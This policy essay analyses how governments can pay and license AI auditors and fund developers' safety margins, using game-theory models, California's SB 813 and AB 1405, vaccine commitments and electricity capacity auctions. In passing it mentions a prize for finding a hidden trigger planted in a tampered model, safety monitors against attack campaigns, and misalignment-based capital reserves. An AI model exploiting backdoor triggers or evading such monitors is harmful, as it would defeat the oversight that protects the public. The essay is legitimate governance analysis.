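Clark and Hadfield were more hopeful about medical devices. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private auditor, which the manufacturer pays. Officials audit the auditors, partly by watching them work, and an auditor that wanted to escape discipline would have to win over several governments at once. Participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, by which time there were 14 auditors. The growth shows that manufacturers liked having one audit instead of five, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to say how well the audits worked.

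### Paying private regulators to look hard

A private regulator can save money by testing badly, and the government may not notice. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory in *Both Eyes Open* to find out which government payments would prevent this.

In the model, a regulator first decides whether to be careful or careless. A careful regulator spends more on staff and tools and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one never does. The AI companies see which kind of regulator they have and then decide whether to do their safety work.

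The companies race in pairs for a prize worth 100 per period to a safe winner. Safety work costs 1. A company that skips it works 1.5 times as fast, but has a 60% risk of a disaster that destroys its gains. If the regulator catches it, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company. Two safe companies have an equal chance of winning, so each earns 50 − 1 = 49 on average. An unsafe company that races a safe one and is never caught earns 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60. The same formulas give the other results:

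| Regulator | Company's choice | Earnings if the rival is safe | Earnings if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Careless | Unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| Careful | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| Careful | Unsafe | 44 | 19 |

Under a careless regulator, each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose to be unsafe and earn 30 each, although they would earn 49 each if both were safe. Under a careful regulator, each earns more by being safe, again whatever its rival does. On these figures, the regulator has to catch about 41% of unsafe companies to make safety the more profitable choice.

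Regulation does not always help in this model. Let p be the chance that an unsafe company avoids disaster and s its speed advantage. Ignoring the small cost of safety work, the companies are better off safe when p × s is below 1, but without regulation they tend to choose safety only when it is below 1/3. Bova and colleagues call the range from 1/3 to 1 the dilemma zone. In the example, p × s is 0.6, which falls in this zone.

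The next table shows what the regulator earns if careful testing costs it an extra $1 million and the government's payment is $1.2 million, assuming that companies behave safely under a careful regulator and unsafely under a careless one.

| Government payment | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1 million | $0 |
| Flat fee | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Bounty for catching unsafe conduct | −$1 million | $0 |
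| Fee that the government takes back after a miss | $0.2 million | $0 |

A flat fee fails because careful and careless regulators both receive it, so the careless one is still $1 million better off. A bounty fails because a careful regulator deters its clients from unsafe conduct and then has nobody to catch. A large bounty could pay well while many companies were unsafe, but regulators would lose interest in better tests once the companies improved. A bounty also gives regulators a reason to exaggerate what they find.

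The last row is what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The regulator receives a fee whether or not it finds anything, but has to return it if the government discovers unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. Careful testing then pays if

g > c / (1 − q²)

Here g is the fee, c is the extra cost of careful testing and q is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. q is squared because the companies race in pairs and the regulator keeps its fee only if it catches both. If q is zero, a fee slightly above $1 million is enough. If a careless regulator would catch half of unsafe companies, the fee has to exceed $1.33 million.

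Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied whichever of their peers were doing best. Bounties had almost no effect on behaviour. Vigilant incentives made many, but not all, regulators in the dilemma zone careful. When companies had been safe for a while regardless of who regulated them, some regulators cut back, and unsafe conduct returned.

Reputation can work like a bounty too. If evaluators win contracts mainly by publishing alarming discoveries, an evaluator whose clients have become safer will have fewer of them to publish. Bova and colleagues would rather reward evaluators for being truthful.

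### When the payment would fail

The model assumes that the government discovers every miss. Suppose instead that it discovers a miss with probability d, and that the regulator then loses its fee g and anything else of value F, such as its licence. Careful testing pays if

d × (g + F) > c

If the government discovers a quarter of the regulator's misses and careful testing costs $1 million, the regulator needs to have more than $4 million at stake. A $1.2 million fee is too small, but it would be enough if losing the licence cost the regulator another $3 million. The vigilant incentive and Clark and Hadfield's threat to revoke licences therefore work better together than either alone.

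For catastrophic risks, d would be very low if the government waited for harm to occur, so it would have to back-check some of the tests, as Gujarat did. Bova and colleagues likewise say their scheme needs a government that understands the newest AI systems and can monitor developers independently.

The size of the fee also matters. In the main example, a $1.2 million fee makes regulators careful only where their tests can deter companies from being unsafe. Where companies stay unsafe anyway, even a careful regulator misses so many of them that it usually has to return the fee, so it stops trying. A fee above about $2.8 million would keep regulators careful there too. Bova and colleagues prefer a modest fee because strict regulators would slow development, and society may gain from fast development if the risk is low.

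They use the same reasoning to compare the market with a public regulator that catches the same proportion of unsafe companies. Unlike the market, the public regulator removes unsafe conduct from the whole dilemma zone. But it also punishes companies for taking risks that society would accept, so the market does better when nobody knows how large the risks are.

That advantage largely disappears for catastrophes. Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once harm to outsiders is large enough, for example 20% of the benefit of having the technology sooner. This model therefore doesn't give a government that worries mainly about epidemics a strong argument against inspecting developers itself. The government would need another reason to prefer the market, such as being unable to hire enough inspectors.

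### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

The first, SB 813, creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state has designated as expert in assessing risk. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria. An applicant must describe its qualifications and proposed tests. The developer can pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control.

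The agency must set procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence or honesty. The list does not explicitly include missing a dangerous flaw, although missing several might cast doubt on an IVO's competence. Clark and Hadfield's design differs mainly in that a private regulator keeps its licence by achieving a measurable result.

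SB 813 gives developers one reason to hire an IVO voluntarily. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the meaning is unclear but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An earlier version of the bill might have given developers of certified models much stronger protection, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The weaker wording is safer for the public, because developers who could get immunity through certification would look for the most lenient certifier.

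The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody can sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes an audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already makes it publish, but it might not include a test of whether the developer's model can help make a virus, unless state law requires that test.

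Registered auditors cannot check their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would be likely to affect their judgment. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the legislature weakened a rule about auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job only during the audit, so they can start negotiating with the company as soon as it ends.

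The audited company receives a report, which must describe the results, the limits of the audit, how to fix any deficiencies and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The state publishes information about the auditor but has no general duty to publish the report. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the state's attorney general.

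Newsom soon brought the deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, requires the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 did, and the auditor register by 1 December 2027. The state cannot designate its first IVO until it has published the criteria.

The order also called for advice on going further, including whether IVOs should work inside large frontier developers. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the November reply recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also give the state the power to order a model shut down in an emergency. In December 2026, California's audits were still voluntary.

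### Rules that require an outside evaluation

Illinois' SB 315 takes the approach that California has so far only considered, and provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose risks on a large scale. The code makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for developers that look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. A developer that cannot find an evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This second exception is realistic while specialists are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the supply grow.

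| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an evaluation? | Nobody | Nobody, but a covered audit needs a registered auditor from 2029 | Developers that sign, for their riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What becomes available? | A yearly report to the state on the IVO's methods and changes in its funding | Public details of the auditor; the company receives the audit report | A report to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
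| What can follow from a failure? | The IVO can lose its designation | The auditor can lose its registration | The AI Office can act against a developer that breaches the AI Act |
| Position in December 2026 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed; register due by 1 December 2027 | In use, but voluntary |

The California penalties in the table apply to the auditor. If an IVO reports that a model is dangerous, SB 813 does not stop the developer from releasing it. The report could still hurt the developer's case in court, because a victim's lawyer could argue that the company ignored a warning it had paid for.

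### Finding out who is competent

Licensing does little if the government can't tell good evaluators from bad ones. One way to tell is accreditation, a formal finding that an organisation is competent to do a particular kind of check. In established industries, the accrediting body compares the organisation's work with an agreed standard. AI evaluation has few such standards, so Britain's 2025 plan for third-party AI assurance starts with individual evaluators, through a code of ethics and a description of the skills they need. These could later support professional certification.

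A regulator could also test applicants directly. Suppose it prepares 20 copies of a model, each with one hidden flaw, and expects a careful evaluator to find 60% of the flaws and a careless one 20%. If an applicant must find at least eight to pass, a careful evaluator passes about 98% of the time and a careless one about 3%. This test would be closer to Clark and Hadfield's idea of judging results than a review of the applicant's paperwork would be. The regulator should later slip a few prepared models into the evaluator's ordinary work, since an evaluator may try harder when it knows it is being tested.

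Competent evaluators can still differ widely in how thoroughly they check. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, in which the auditor reports finding no sign of a problem, from reasonable assurance, in which the auditor has done enough work to state that the accounts are sound. If a developer has falsified ten of its 100 test records, an auditor who checks five at random has a 42% chance of picking at least one falsified record, while one who checks 20 has a 90% chance. If neither picks one, both can truthfully write that they examined a random sample and found nothing wrong.

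The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers, proposed four assurance levels in January 2026. They range from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would help readers avoid treating all audits as equal. It would also let lawmakers require higher levels of assurance from the developers whose models are most dangerous. California's laws set no levels, although AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the limits of their work.

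### Speed, expertise and leniency

Supporters of licensed evaluators argue that developers should not be the only judges of their own systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Clark and Hadfield add that private organisations can pay more than a government and change their methods faster. OpenAI supported both California laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

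BSA, the software industry's trade association, opposed them. It argues that legislators should first decide whether and where independent verification is necessary, and that a state designation could favour particular test methods too early. The California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection to AB 1405 as originally drafted, telling legislators that a register without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", as Citizen Portal reports.

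The Chamber's warning is fair, because a buyer can learn from a register who is allowed to do audits but very little about who does them well. The warning is also a reason for states to test applicants, which they can do before the profession agrees on its standards. BSA's question is a good one for a company that uses AI to sort invoices, but the answer seems fairly clear for developers whose models could help cause mass deaths.

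A more serious objection is that evaluators will compete on leniency. Suppose two licensed evaluators each charge $1 million. The strict one finds a flaw serious enough to delay release in 20% of models and the lenient one in 5%, and each delay costs the developer $50 million. Choosing the lenient evaluator saves the developer an average of $7.5 million, more than seven times the fee, so even halving the price would hardly affect the choice. Clark and Hadfield cite evidence that Standard & Poor's, after errors had damaged its reputation, won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

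SB 813's ban on payment by result does not solve this, because the developer can still choose the evaluator most likely to pass it. The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the state would discover it. The most direct remedy is for the state to assign the evaluator, as Gujarat did.

A public inspectorate would go further by replacing the private evaluators, so inspectors would not need to win developers' business. But the FAA is also a public body, and its managers overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing to account. An inspectorate would also struggle to hire specialists, as CAISI does.

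The choice between a competitive market of auditors and evaluators assigned by the state should depend on how many companies need auditing. Thousands of businesses use AI for ordinary purposes, so a competitive market of licensed auditors could work for them, with the state checking a sample. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the state should require an annual audit of each, assign the evaluator itself and receive the full report. It should also keep enough staff to repeat some of the tests and to take over if the only suitable evaluator loses its licence.

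## Paying developers for verified safety margins

An audit can reveal that a developer's safeguards are too weak for its next model, but it doesn't fund stronger ones. A government could pay the developer to hold a wider safety margin. It should pay only for a margin the developer would not otherwise hold, and only if someone can check that the margin exists.

Frontier developers are not short of money, so the payments are meant to change how they spend it. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) compares AI safety with drugs for rare diseases, which large pharmaceutical companies neglected until a 1983 US law rewarded them for the research. The companies could already afford this research, but the law changed which projects they funded next, and hundreds of new drugs followed.

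### Who loses money if the safeguard fails

Suppose a government wants a developer to build a second monitoring system. It will probably cost $20 million, but it could cost $60 million or fail altogether.

Under cost reimbursement, the government pays whatever the developer spends, often with a fixed fee on top. Developers will accept very uncertain work on these terms because the government pays for overruns and for work that fails. A tax credit is a partial version that refunds a share of the spending. Either way, an auditor has to check that the developer spent the money on safety.

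Under a fixed-price contract, the government might pay $30 million for a system that passes an agreed test. The developer bears any overrun, so if it can't predict the cost, it will ask for much more or refuse the contract. If the test is poor, the government may buy a system that does little beyond passing it.

A prize goes to the first developer to reach a target. Suppose five developers would each have to spend $20 million to compete, they have equal chances, and there is an 80% chance that one of them succeeds. Each then has a 16% chance of winning, so none will enter for a prize of less than $125 million. With a prize of that size, the developers bear the risk of failing, but the government still pays $100 million on average, the full cost of the five attempts.

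*AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends prizes when nobody can predict the winner and anyone can check the answer. It cites a $50,000 competition to find the hidden trigger in a model that the organisers had tampered with. Testing a proposed trigger shows whether it sets off the hidden behaviour. The post argues that a similar prize for alignment is unlikely to work, because nobody can specify a solution in enough detail. Prizes also suit discoveries better than upkeep, since nothing obliges the winner to keep a safeguard running after collecting the money.

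An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a stated price if someone develops one that meets a specification. A capacity payment is a regular payment for being able to deliver something when the buyer needs it.

| Contract | When the government pays | Who bears the cost of failure | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reimbursement | As the developer spends | The government | The money went on safety work |
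| Fixed price | On delivery | The developer | The safeguard passes the agreed test |
| Prize | When someone reaches the target | Every developer that tried | The winner reached the target |
| Advance market commitment | As users take up the finished product | The developer, until its product qualifies | The product meets the specification and people use it |
| Capacity payment | Throughout the contract | The developer, up to the maximum penalty | The safeguard is ready and works when called on |

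### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The existing vaccine covered the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines for the strains common in poorer ones were in late trials. Their makers had little reason to build large factories for customers who couldn't pay much. They also faced a hold-up problem. Once a company has built its factory, buyers can push the price down until it barely covers the running costs, so a company that expects this builds too small a factory or none at all.

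Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to solve this problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe the terms of the scheme, which started in 2009:

- Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose.
- A company that promised X million doses a year secured X/200 of the $1.5 billion, because planners expected to need 200 million doses a year.
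- The company received its share as a top-up on its first sales, so it had to deliver vaccine to collect the money.

In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, which secured each company 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Over a ten-year contract for 300 million doses, that is an extra 75 cents a dose.

Linking the money to the promised quantity was important because, if the donors had only topped up the price of every dose, a sole supplier could have run a small factory and still collected the whole fund, though more slowly.

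By 2016, the scheme was distributing more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, the vaccine reached nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved about 700,000 lives, at a cost of $83 per year of healthy life gained.

The vaccine produced these results, but nobody knows how much the advance commitment contributed. The vaccine might have reached the same countries without it, perhaps later or at another price. Kremer and colleagues made a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have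 received the pneumococcal vaccine.

One comparison between two vaccines is weak evidence, and the three economists had helped design the scheme. *Unjournal Evals*, which summarises outside reviews of their paper, notes that the paper did not go through full peer review and calls its estimates "spreadsheet empirics".

Critics also argued that the price was too high because $3.50 exceeded the cost of making a dose. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have taken less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90. But they argue that a donor who doesn't know the lowest acceptable price should offer a high one, because a refusal does far more harm than an overpayment. Under one set of assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that the companies would refuse $2. This argument is reasonable for a cheap vaccine that saves many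 lives, but it is more dangerous for AI safeguards because nobody can count their benefits, so a developer could use it to justify almost any price.

The Center for Global Development counts only a handful of commitments like this one in the 17 years since, and attributes the small number to the size of the commitments, the time they take to design and the shortage of institutions able to run them.

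*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) found that the right design also depends on how close the product is to completion. The buyer mainly has to encourage research when the product is far from completion, but has to encourage enough production when it is nearly ready. In the latter case, the buyer should also expect companies to lobby for a specification that fits their own product and excludes their rivals'.

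In AI, an advance commitment would best suit equipment that engineers can specify exactly. *AI safety prizes* suggests promising to buy a set number of devices that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. A safety margin is harder to buy this way because a safeguard may fail against the next model, whereas a vaccine that works this year will usually work next year. The buyer therefore also has to pay for the safeguard's upkeep.

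### Milestone payments for safer AI

No published proposal appears to apply capacity payments to AI safeguards. The closest, *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), proposes milestone payments. The EU would set a series of safety targets and pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach each one. The targets would also cover usefulness, because otherwise a model could meet them by refusing every request.

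To set the reward, officials would ask a random sample of registered developers what is the smallest reward that would persuade them to compete and what price they would pay for AI chips. Each developer would then have to buy chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would probably be matched with one that had bigger plans, and would then have to pay more for chips than it wanted to.

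The method is ingenious but needs many participants. If only five frontier developers registered, the sample might contain just two or three, and they could agree on their answers beforehand. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion and hope that careful design can reduce it.

Their example of a safety target is factual accuracy, but paying for it would be a poor use of public money for the same reason as paying for TruthfulQA scores. Paying for resistance to virus-related attacks would buy more of what the market does not supply.

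### How a capacity auction could work for AI

The following scheme is an illustration. A government wants three reserves in case criminals start using AI models to make viruses:

- an emergency setting on every frontier model that withstands 600 hours of expert attack instead of the usual 300, but also refuses many legitimate questions from biologists, so developers leave it off in normal times
- 3,000 chips that evaluators can use for urgent tests
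- a response team that can start work within four hours

| Step | Electricity in PJM | Illustration for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Define the product | One dependable megawatt, available for a year | The three reserves, available for a year |
| Accredit the suppliers | Rate each type of plant by what it adds when supply is shortest | Rate each safeguard by what it adds to those already in place |
| Clear the auction | Accept the cheapest offers until they meet demand, with limits on price | Do the same for chips and response teams |
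| Test | Order plants to show that they can run | Hold drills without warning |
| Penalise non-delivery | Charge for each megawatt-hour missing in an emergency | Take back the fee and charge a further penalty |

The first step is already difficult because some safety margins aren't interchangeable. PJM can buy from whichever power station is cheapest because one station's megawatt can replace another's. But an emergency setting on one developer's model doesn't stop an attacker who uses a different model, so the government needs that setting from every developer and can't choose between them in an auction. Cloud companies and evaluators could compete to supply chips and response teams, because chips can serve any developer and so can a response team with enough access.

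The government itself would have to set the price for the emergency setting. RAP, a non-profit that advises on energy policy, describes older electricity schemes of this kind, in which officials calculated how much more money the most expensive plant needed to cover its costs. Europe is replacing these schemes with competitive purchases. A government buying from five AI developers may not have that option, so it would need access to their accounts.

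Accreditation stops the government from paying twice for the same protection. A simple rating is

credit = risk removed by adding this safeguard / risk removed by adding a perfect one

Suppose 4% of attack campaigns get past a model's existing safeguards. A monitor of a new design would cut this to 2%, so it earns a credit of 50%. A near copy of the existing monitor would cut it only to 3.5%, because the same attacks defeat both, so it earns 12.5%. If the two cost the same, the new design gives the government four times the reduction in successful attacks for its money.

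The auction then sets a price. Suppose four cloud companies each offer 1,000 chips for a year, at $8 million, $9 million, $11 million and $15 million. They can charge less than the usual rent because the chips can do other work until an emergency. The government needs 3,000 chips, so it accepts the three cheapest offers and pays each company $11 million, the highest of the accepted offers. The cheapest supplier gets $3 million more than it asked for, which rewards it for keeping its costs down.

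PJM normally holds its main auction three years before delivery, which gives companies time to build. *AI data centres are forcing U.S. electricity to be planned* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the price in the 2026/27 auction reached the cap of $329.17 per megawatt per day. At that price, a station with 100 dependable megawatts would receive about $12 million for the year on top of its electricity sales. Three years is too long for AI because nobody can specify the safeguards that a model three generations away will need, though chips and trained staff are easier to arrange early.

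Some economists doubt that buyers should pay for capacity at all. Knowledge Problem's *An attempt to remedy the consequences of a distortionary policy* argues that "the artificial capacity product has no intrinsic value to customers", who want reliable electricity rather than a reserve margin. Similarly, 3,000 idle chips have no intrinsic value, and they help prevent an epidemic only if the tests find the flaw and the developer can fix it in time.

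### What happened in Winter Storm Elliott

In December 2022, a severe winter storm tested PJM's capacity market. Temperatures fell sharply on 23 December, and by the next morning breakdowns and fuel shortages had disabled about 46,000 MW of generation, almost a quarter of PJM's capacity. Gas-fired plants accounted for roughly 70% of the lost output. Some had frozen equipment, while others could not get gas. PJM asked customers to use less electricity and avoided the rolling blackouts that occurred in neighbouring parts of Tennessee and the Carolinas.

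PJM had already paid these plants to be available. Its rules charged them around $3,000 for each megawatt-hour they failed to deliver during an emergency, and shared the money among plants that delivered more than required. The emergency lasted about 23 hours in total. A plant that produced nothing could owe more than $50,000 per megawatt, while its annual capacity payment was about $18,000 per megawatt in much of the region.

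The charges came to about $1.8 billion. Many owners disputed them, arguing among other things that PJM had mismanaged the emergency and called on plants too late. In a settlement that federal regulators approved in December 2023, PJM cut the total to about $1.2 billion. By then Lincoln Power, which owned two gas plants in Illinois, had filed for bankruptcy, citing the penalties.

PJM then changed how it rates power stations. Its earlier method largely treated breakdowns at different plants as independent. Regulators approved a new method, along with stricter tests, in January 2024. It gives more weight to extreme weather that disables many plants at once. In the first auction under the new rules, PJM credited a typical gas turbine with 62% of its full output, or 79% if it could burn a second fuel.

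The 17-point difference between the two turbines is a useful precedent for AI because it rewards owners for removing a common cause of failure. The higher credit for a monitor with a new design would do the same.

PJM's penalties are harder to copy. Power stations face emergencies every few years, so PJM can charge them for real failures. An AI reserve might never face a real emergency, and if it failed in one, the developer might no longer exist to pay the penalty. The government should therefore attach the main penalties to drills. If a developer could save $10 million a year by quietly disbanding its response team, and drills had an 80% chance of exposing this, the lost fee and penalty together would have to exceed $12.5 million to deter it.

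The developer should also set money aside to pay the penalty. *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk* proposes that AI companies hold a capital reserve that depends on how misaligned their models appear to be, much as banks hold capital against risky loans. Calculating that reserve would require reliable measures of misalignment. A penalty reserve would be easier to calculate because the contract fixes the maximum penalty.

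### Paying for what would have happened anyway

A payment has additionality if it produces something that would not have happened without it. Suppose a government pays each of five developers $40 million to hold a wider safety margin, and three had already planned to do so. The $200 million buys only two additional margins, at $100 million each. The government can't rely on developers to report their plans truthfully, because each gains by claiming it had none.

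*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give a 25% tax credit for safety and security research to developers that spend more on it than they did the previous year. The cost to the government depends heavily on whether the credit applies to all of a developer's spending or only to the increase. Suppose a developer spends $100 million this year and would spend $110 million next year even without the credit. The government would pay it $27.5 million for no additional research if the credit applied to all of its spending, and $2.5 million if it applied only to the increase.

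A baseline that moves each year also rewards developers more for alternating their spending than for raising it permanently. If the credit covers only increases, a developer that permanently raises its spending from $100 million to $120 million gets $5 million once, while one that alternates between the two amounts gets $5 million every other year. A baseline fixed before anyone announced the scheme would avoid this problem, but it would go out of date as the company grew.

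Developers could also relabel ordinary work as safety research without changing their plans. ARI lists eight kinds of qualifying research, including data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, which many companies would pursue for commercial reasons. Arbel considers elaborate schemes to divert the money unlikely, since developers already invest so heavily in capabilities that a modest subsidy would add little, but relabelling doesn't require an elaborate scheme. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) also proposes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers, which would help if someone could show that the work had made no difference.

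A subsidy can also displace safety work at other companies. In Tsoy's model of a developer and eight travel agencies, each agency tops up the developer's safety training until the total reaches the level it wants. On the earlier figures, if a government paid half of the developer's training costs, the developer would raise its training from 4 units to 16. Each agency would then cut its own from 8 units to 6. The $750,000 subsidy would save the companies money, but accidents would be just as common as before.

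Paying half of the agencies' training costs instead would reduce accidents by about 29%. It would cost roughly $5.3 million, partly because the developer would stop its own extra training. The model excludes catastrophes, but a government buying a safety margin should still consider who might reduce their own safety efforts as a result.

### Few sellers and threats to withhold safety

An auction works badly when one company controls too much of the supply. Suppose the two cheapest cloud companies in the chip auction belong to the same owner. With both offers in, the price is $11 million and the owner makes a $5 million profit. If the owner withdraws the $9 million offer, the government has to accept the most expensive one, and the price rises to $15 million. The owner then makes $7 million while selling half as much, and the government's bill rises from $33 million to $45 million. PJM guards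 against this by requiring most existing power stations to take part and by limiting the prices that powerful sellers can ask.

The emergency setting gives each developer even more bargaining power, because only the developer can install it properly on its own model. A developer could threaten to drop the safeguard unless the government pays more. Electricity grids have a milder version of this problem. When an owner announces that it will close a power station the grid needs, the grid operator often has to pay the owner to keep it open.

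A developer that expects the government to pay for improvements can leave its safeguards weak until the scheme begins, without making an open threat. The government can limit this by making a minimum level of safeguards compulsory and paying only for improvements above that level. It should also use past test records to set the baseline for measuring improvement, and refuse to pay any developer that has recently weakened its safeguards.

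Inviting new suppliers helps with chips and response teams. The vaccine donors reserved part of their fund for later suppliers, which may have encouraged the Serum Institute of India to enter, reportedly at $2 a dose. Kremer and colleagues warn that such reserves weaken the reward for the first supplier, especially if the product is far from ready.

### Effort moves to whatever the buyer measures

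Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in a 1991 paper why paying for measured results can make overall performance worse. An employee with several tasks has limited time and attention, so if the employer pays for only one task, the employee does more of it and less of the others. Paying teachers by exam results, for instance, may lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. If the neglected tasks are important enough, the employer does better by paying a flat wage.

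Suppose an AI model could lead to an epidemic in two ways. An outsider might extract instructions from it, or a thief might steal the model and remove its safeguards. Each has a probability of 0.4% a year. The developer spends $20 million a year on safety, and every $5 million spent on either risk halves it. The government can measure resistance to extraction but not to theft.

| How the developer spends $20 million | Risk from extraction | Risk from theft | Total |
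|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All on extraction | 0.025% | 0.4% | 0.425% |

If the government pays only for resistance to extraction and the developer moves all its spending there, the measured risk falls to a quarter of its previous level while the total risk more than doubles. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, a post that favours such payments, accepts that the teams competing for them will "be laser focused on whatever we specify".

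Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests two remedies. The buyer can weaken the reward for the measured task, for example by paying most of the fee for meeting a minimum on both risks and only a little for extra hours of resistance. The buyer can also give the measurable work to separate people. A standby team whose only job is to respond within four hours can safely earn a bonus for speed, because it has no other safety work to neglect. Researchers who look for unknown dangers should get a fixed budget.

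### Why backing the careful developer can backfire

A government might avoid these measurement problems by helping the developer that seems most concerned about safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled this policy in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* as a discount on compute, the computing power used to build AI. They found that it does not reliably make disasters less likely.

In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Let Xₚ be the compute spent on performance and Xₛ the compute spent on safety. Performance p and safety s are then

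p = B Xₚ^β

s = A Xₛ^α p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance, and α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its safety s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

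If a developer increases both kinds of spending by a factor of c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α, β and θ all at 0.5, doubling all spending raises safety by 19%. With θ at 1.5, it lowers safety by 16%, because the more powerful system is so much harder to make safe. Cheaper compute for identical developers therefore improves safety only if θ is below α/β. If θ is above α/β, making compute more expensive for everyone would improve safety.

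The effect of helping only one developer depends on why it is careful and on who can cause a disaster.

| Why the developer is more careful | Who can cause a disaster | Effect of subsidising it instead of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does | Only the winner of the race | Safer |
| It thinks safety is somewhat harder to achieve | Only the winner | Often less safe |
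| It thinks safety is harder to achieve | Any developer | Not reliably safer, however large the difference |
| It expects a disaster to cost it more | Any developer | Less safe if θ is low, otherwise uncertain |

Competition explains the surprising results. When the careful developer gets cheaper compute, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to offset the added danger. If the rival gets the discount instead, it feels less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the careful developer cuts its own safety spending by less than the rival adds. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post that uses the same model, suggests that part of the result may depend on assuming that even the loser of the race can cause a disaster. That assumption seems realistic for virus misuse, since criminals don't need the best AI model on the market.

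In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer, careful or not, brings the risk close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can focus on safety. But this result assumes that developers gain nothing from greater performance except a better chance of winning. Such a subsidy would also mean that the government had chosen a monopolist.

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer at many settings but did not prove them mathematically. Their discount also had no conditions, so developers could spend the savings on performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute. A payment for a verified margin is a contract of this kind and should work better than a general subsidy, but it can still leave the developer with extra money for the race. If the government pays $60 million for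 a margin that costs $40 million, the developer has $20 million more to spend on the race. If the developer would have held the margin anyway, it has the full $60 million to spend.

### Requiring the margin by law

Payment's main weakness is that developers can refuse it, and the least careful developer may also be the least willing to let inspectors in. A law requiring safety margins applies to every developer. It also keeps developers from threatening to withhold those margins unless they are paid, because they can't charge for something they already have to do.

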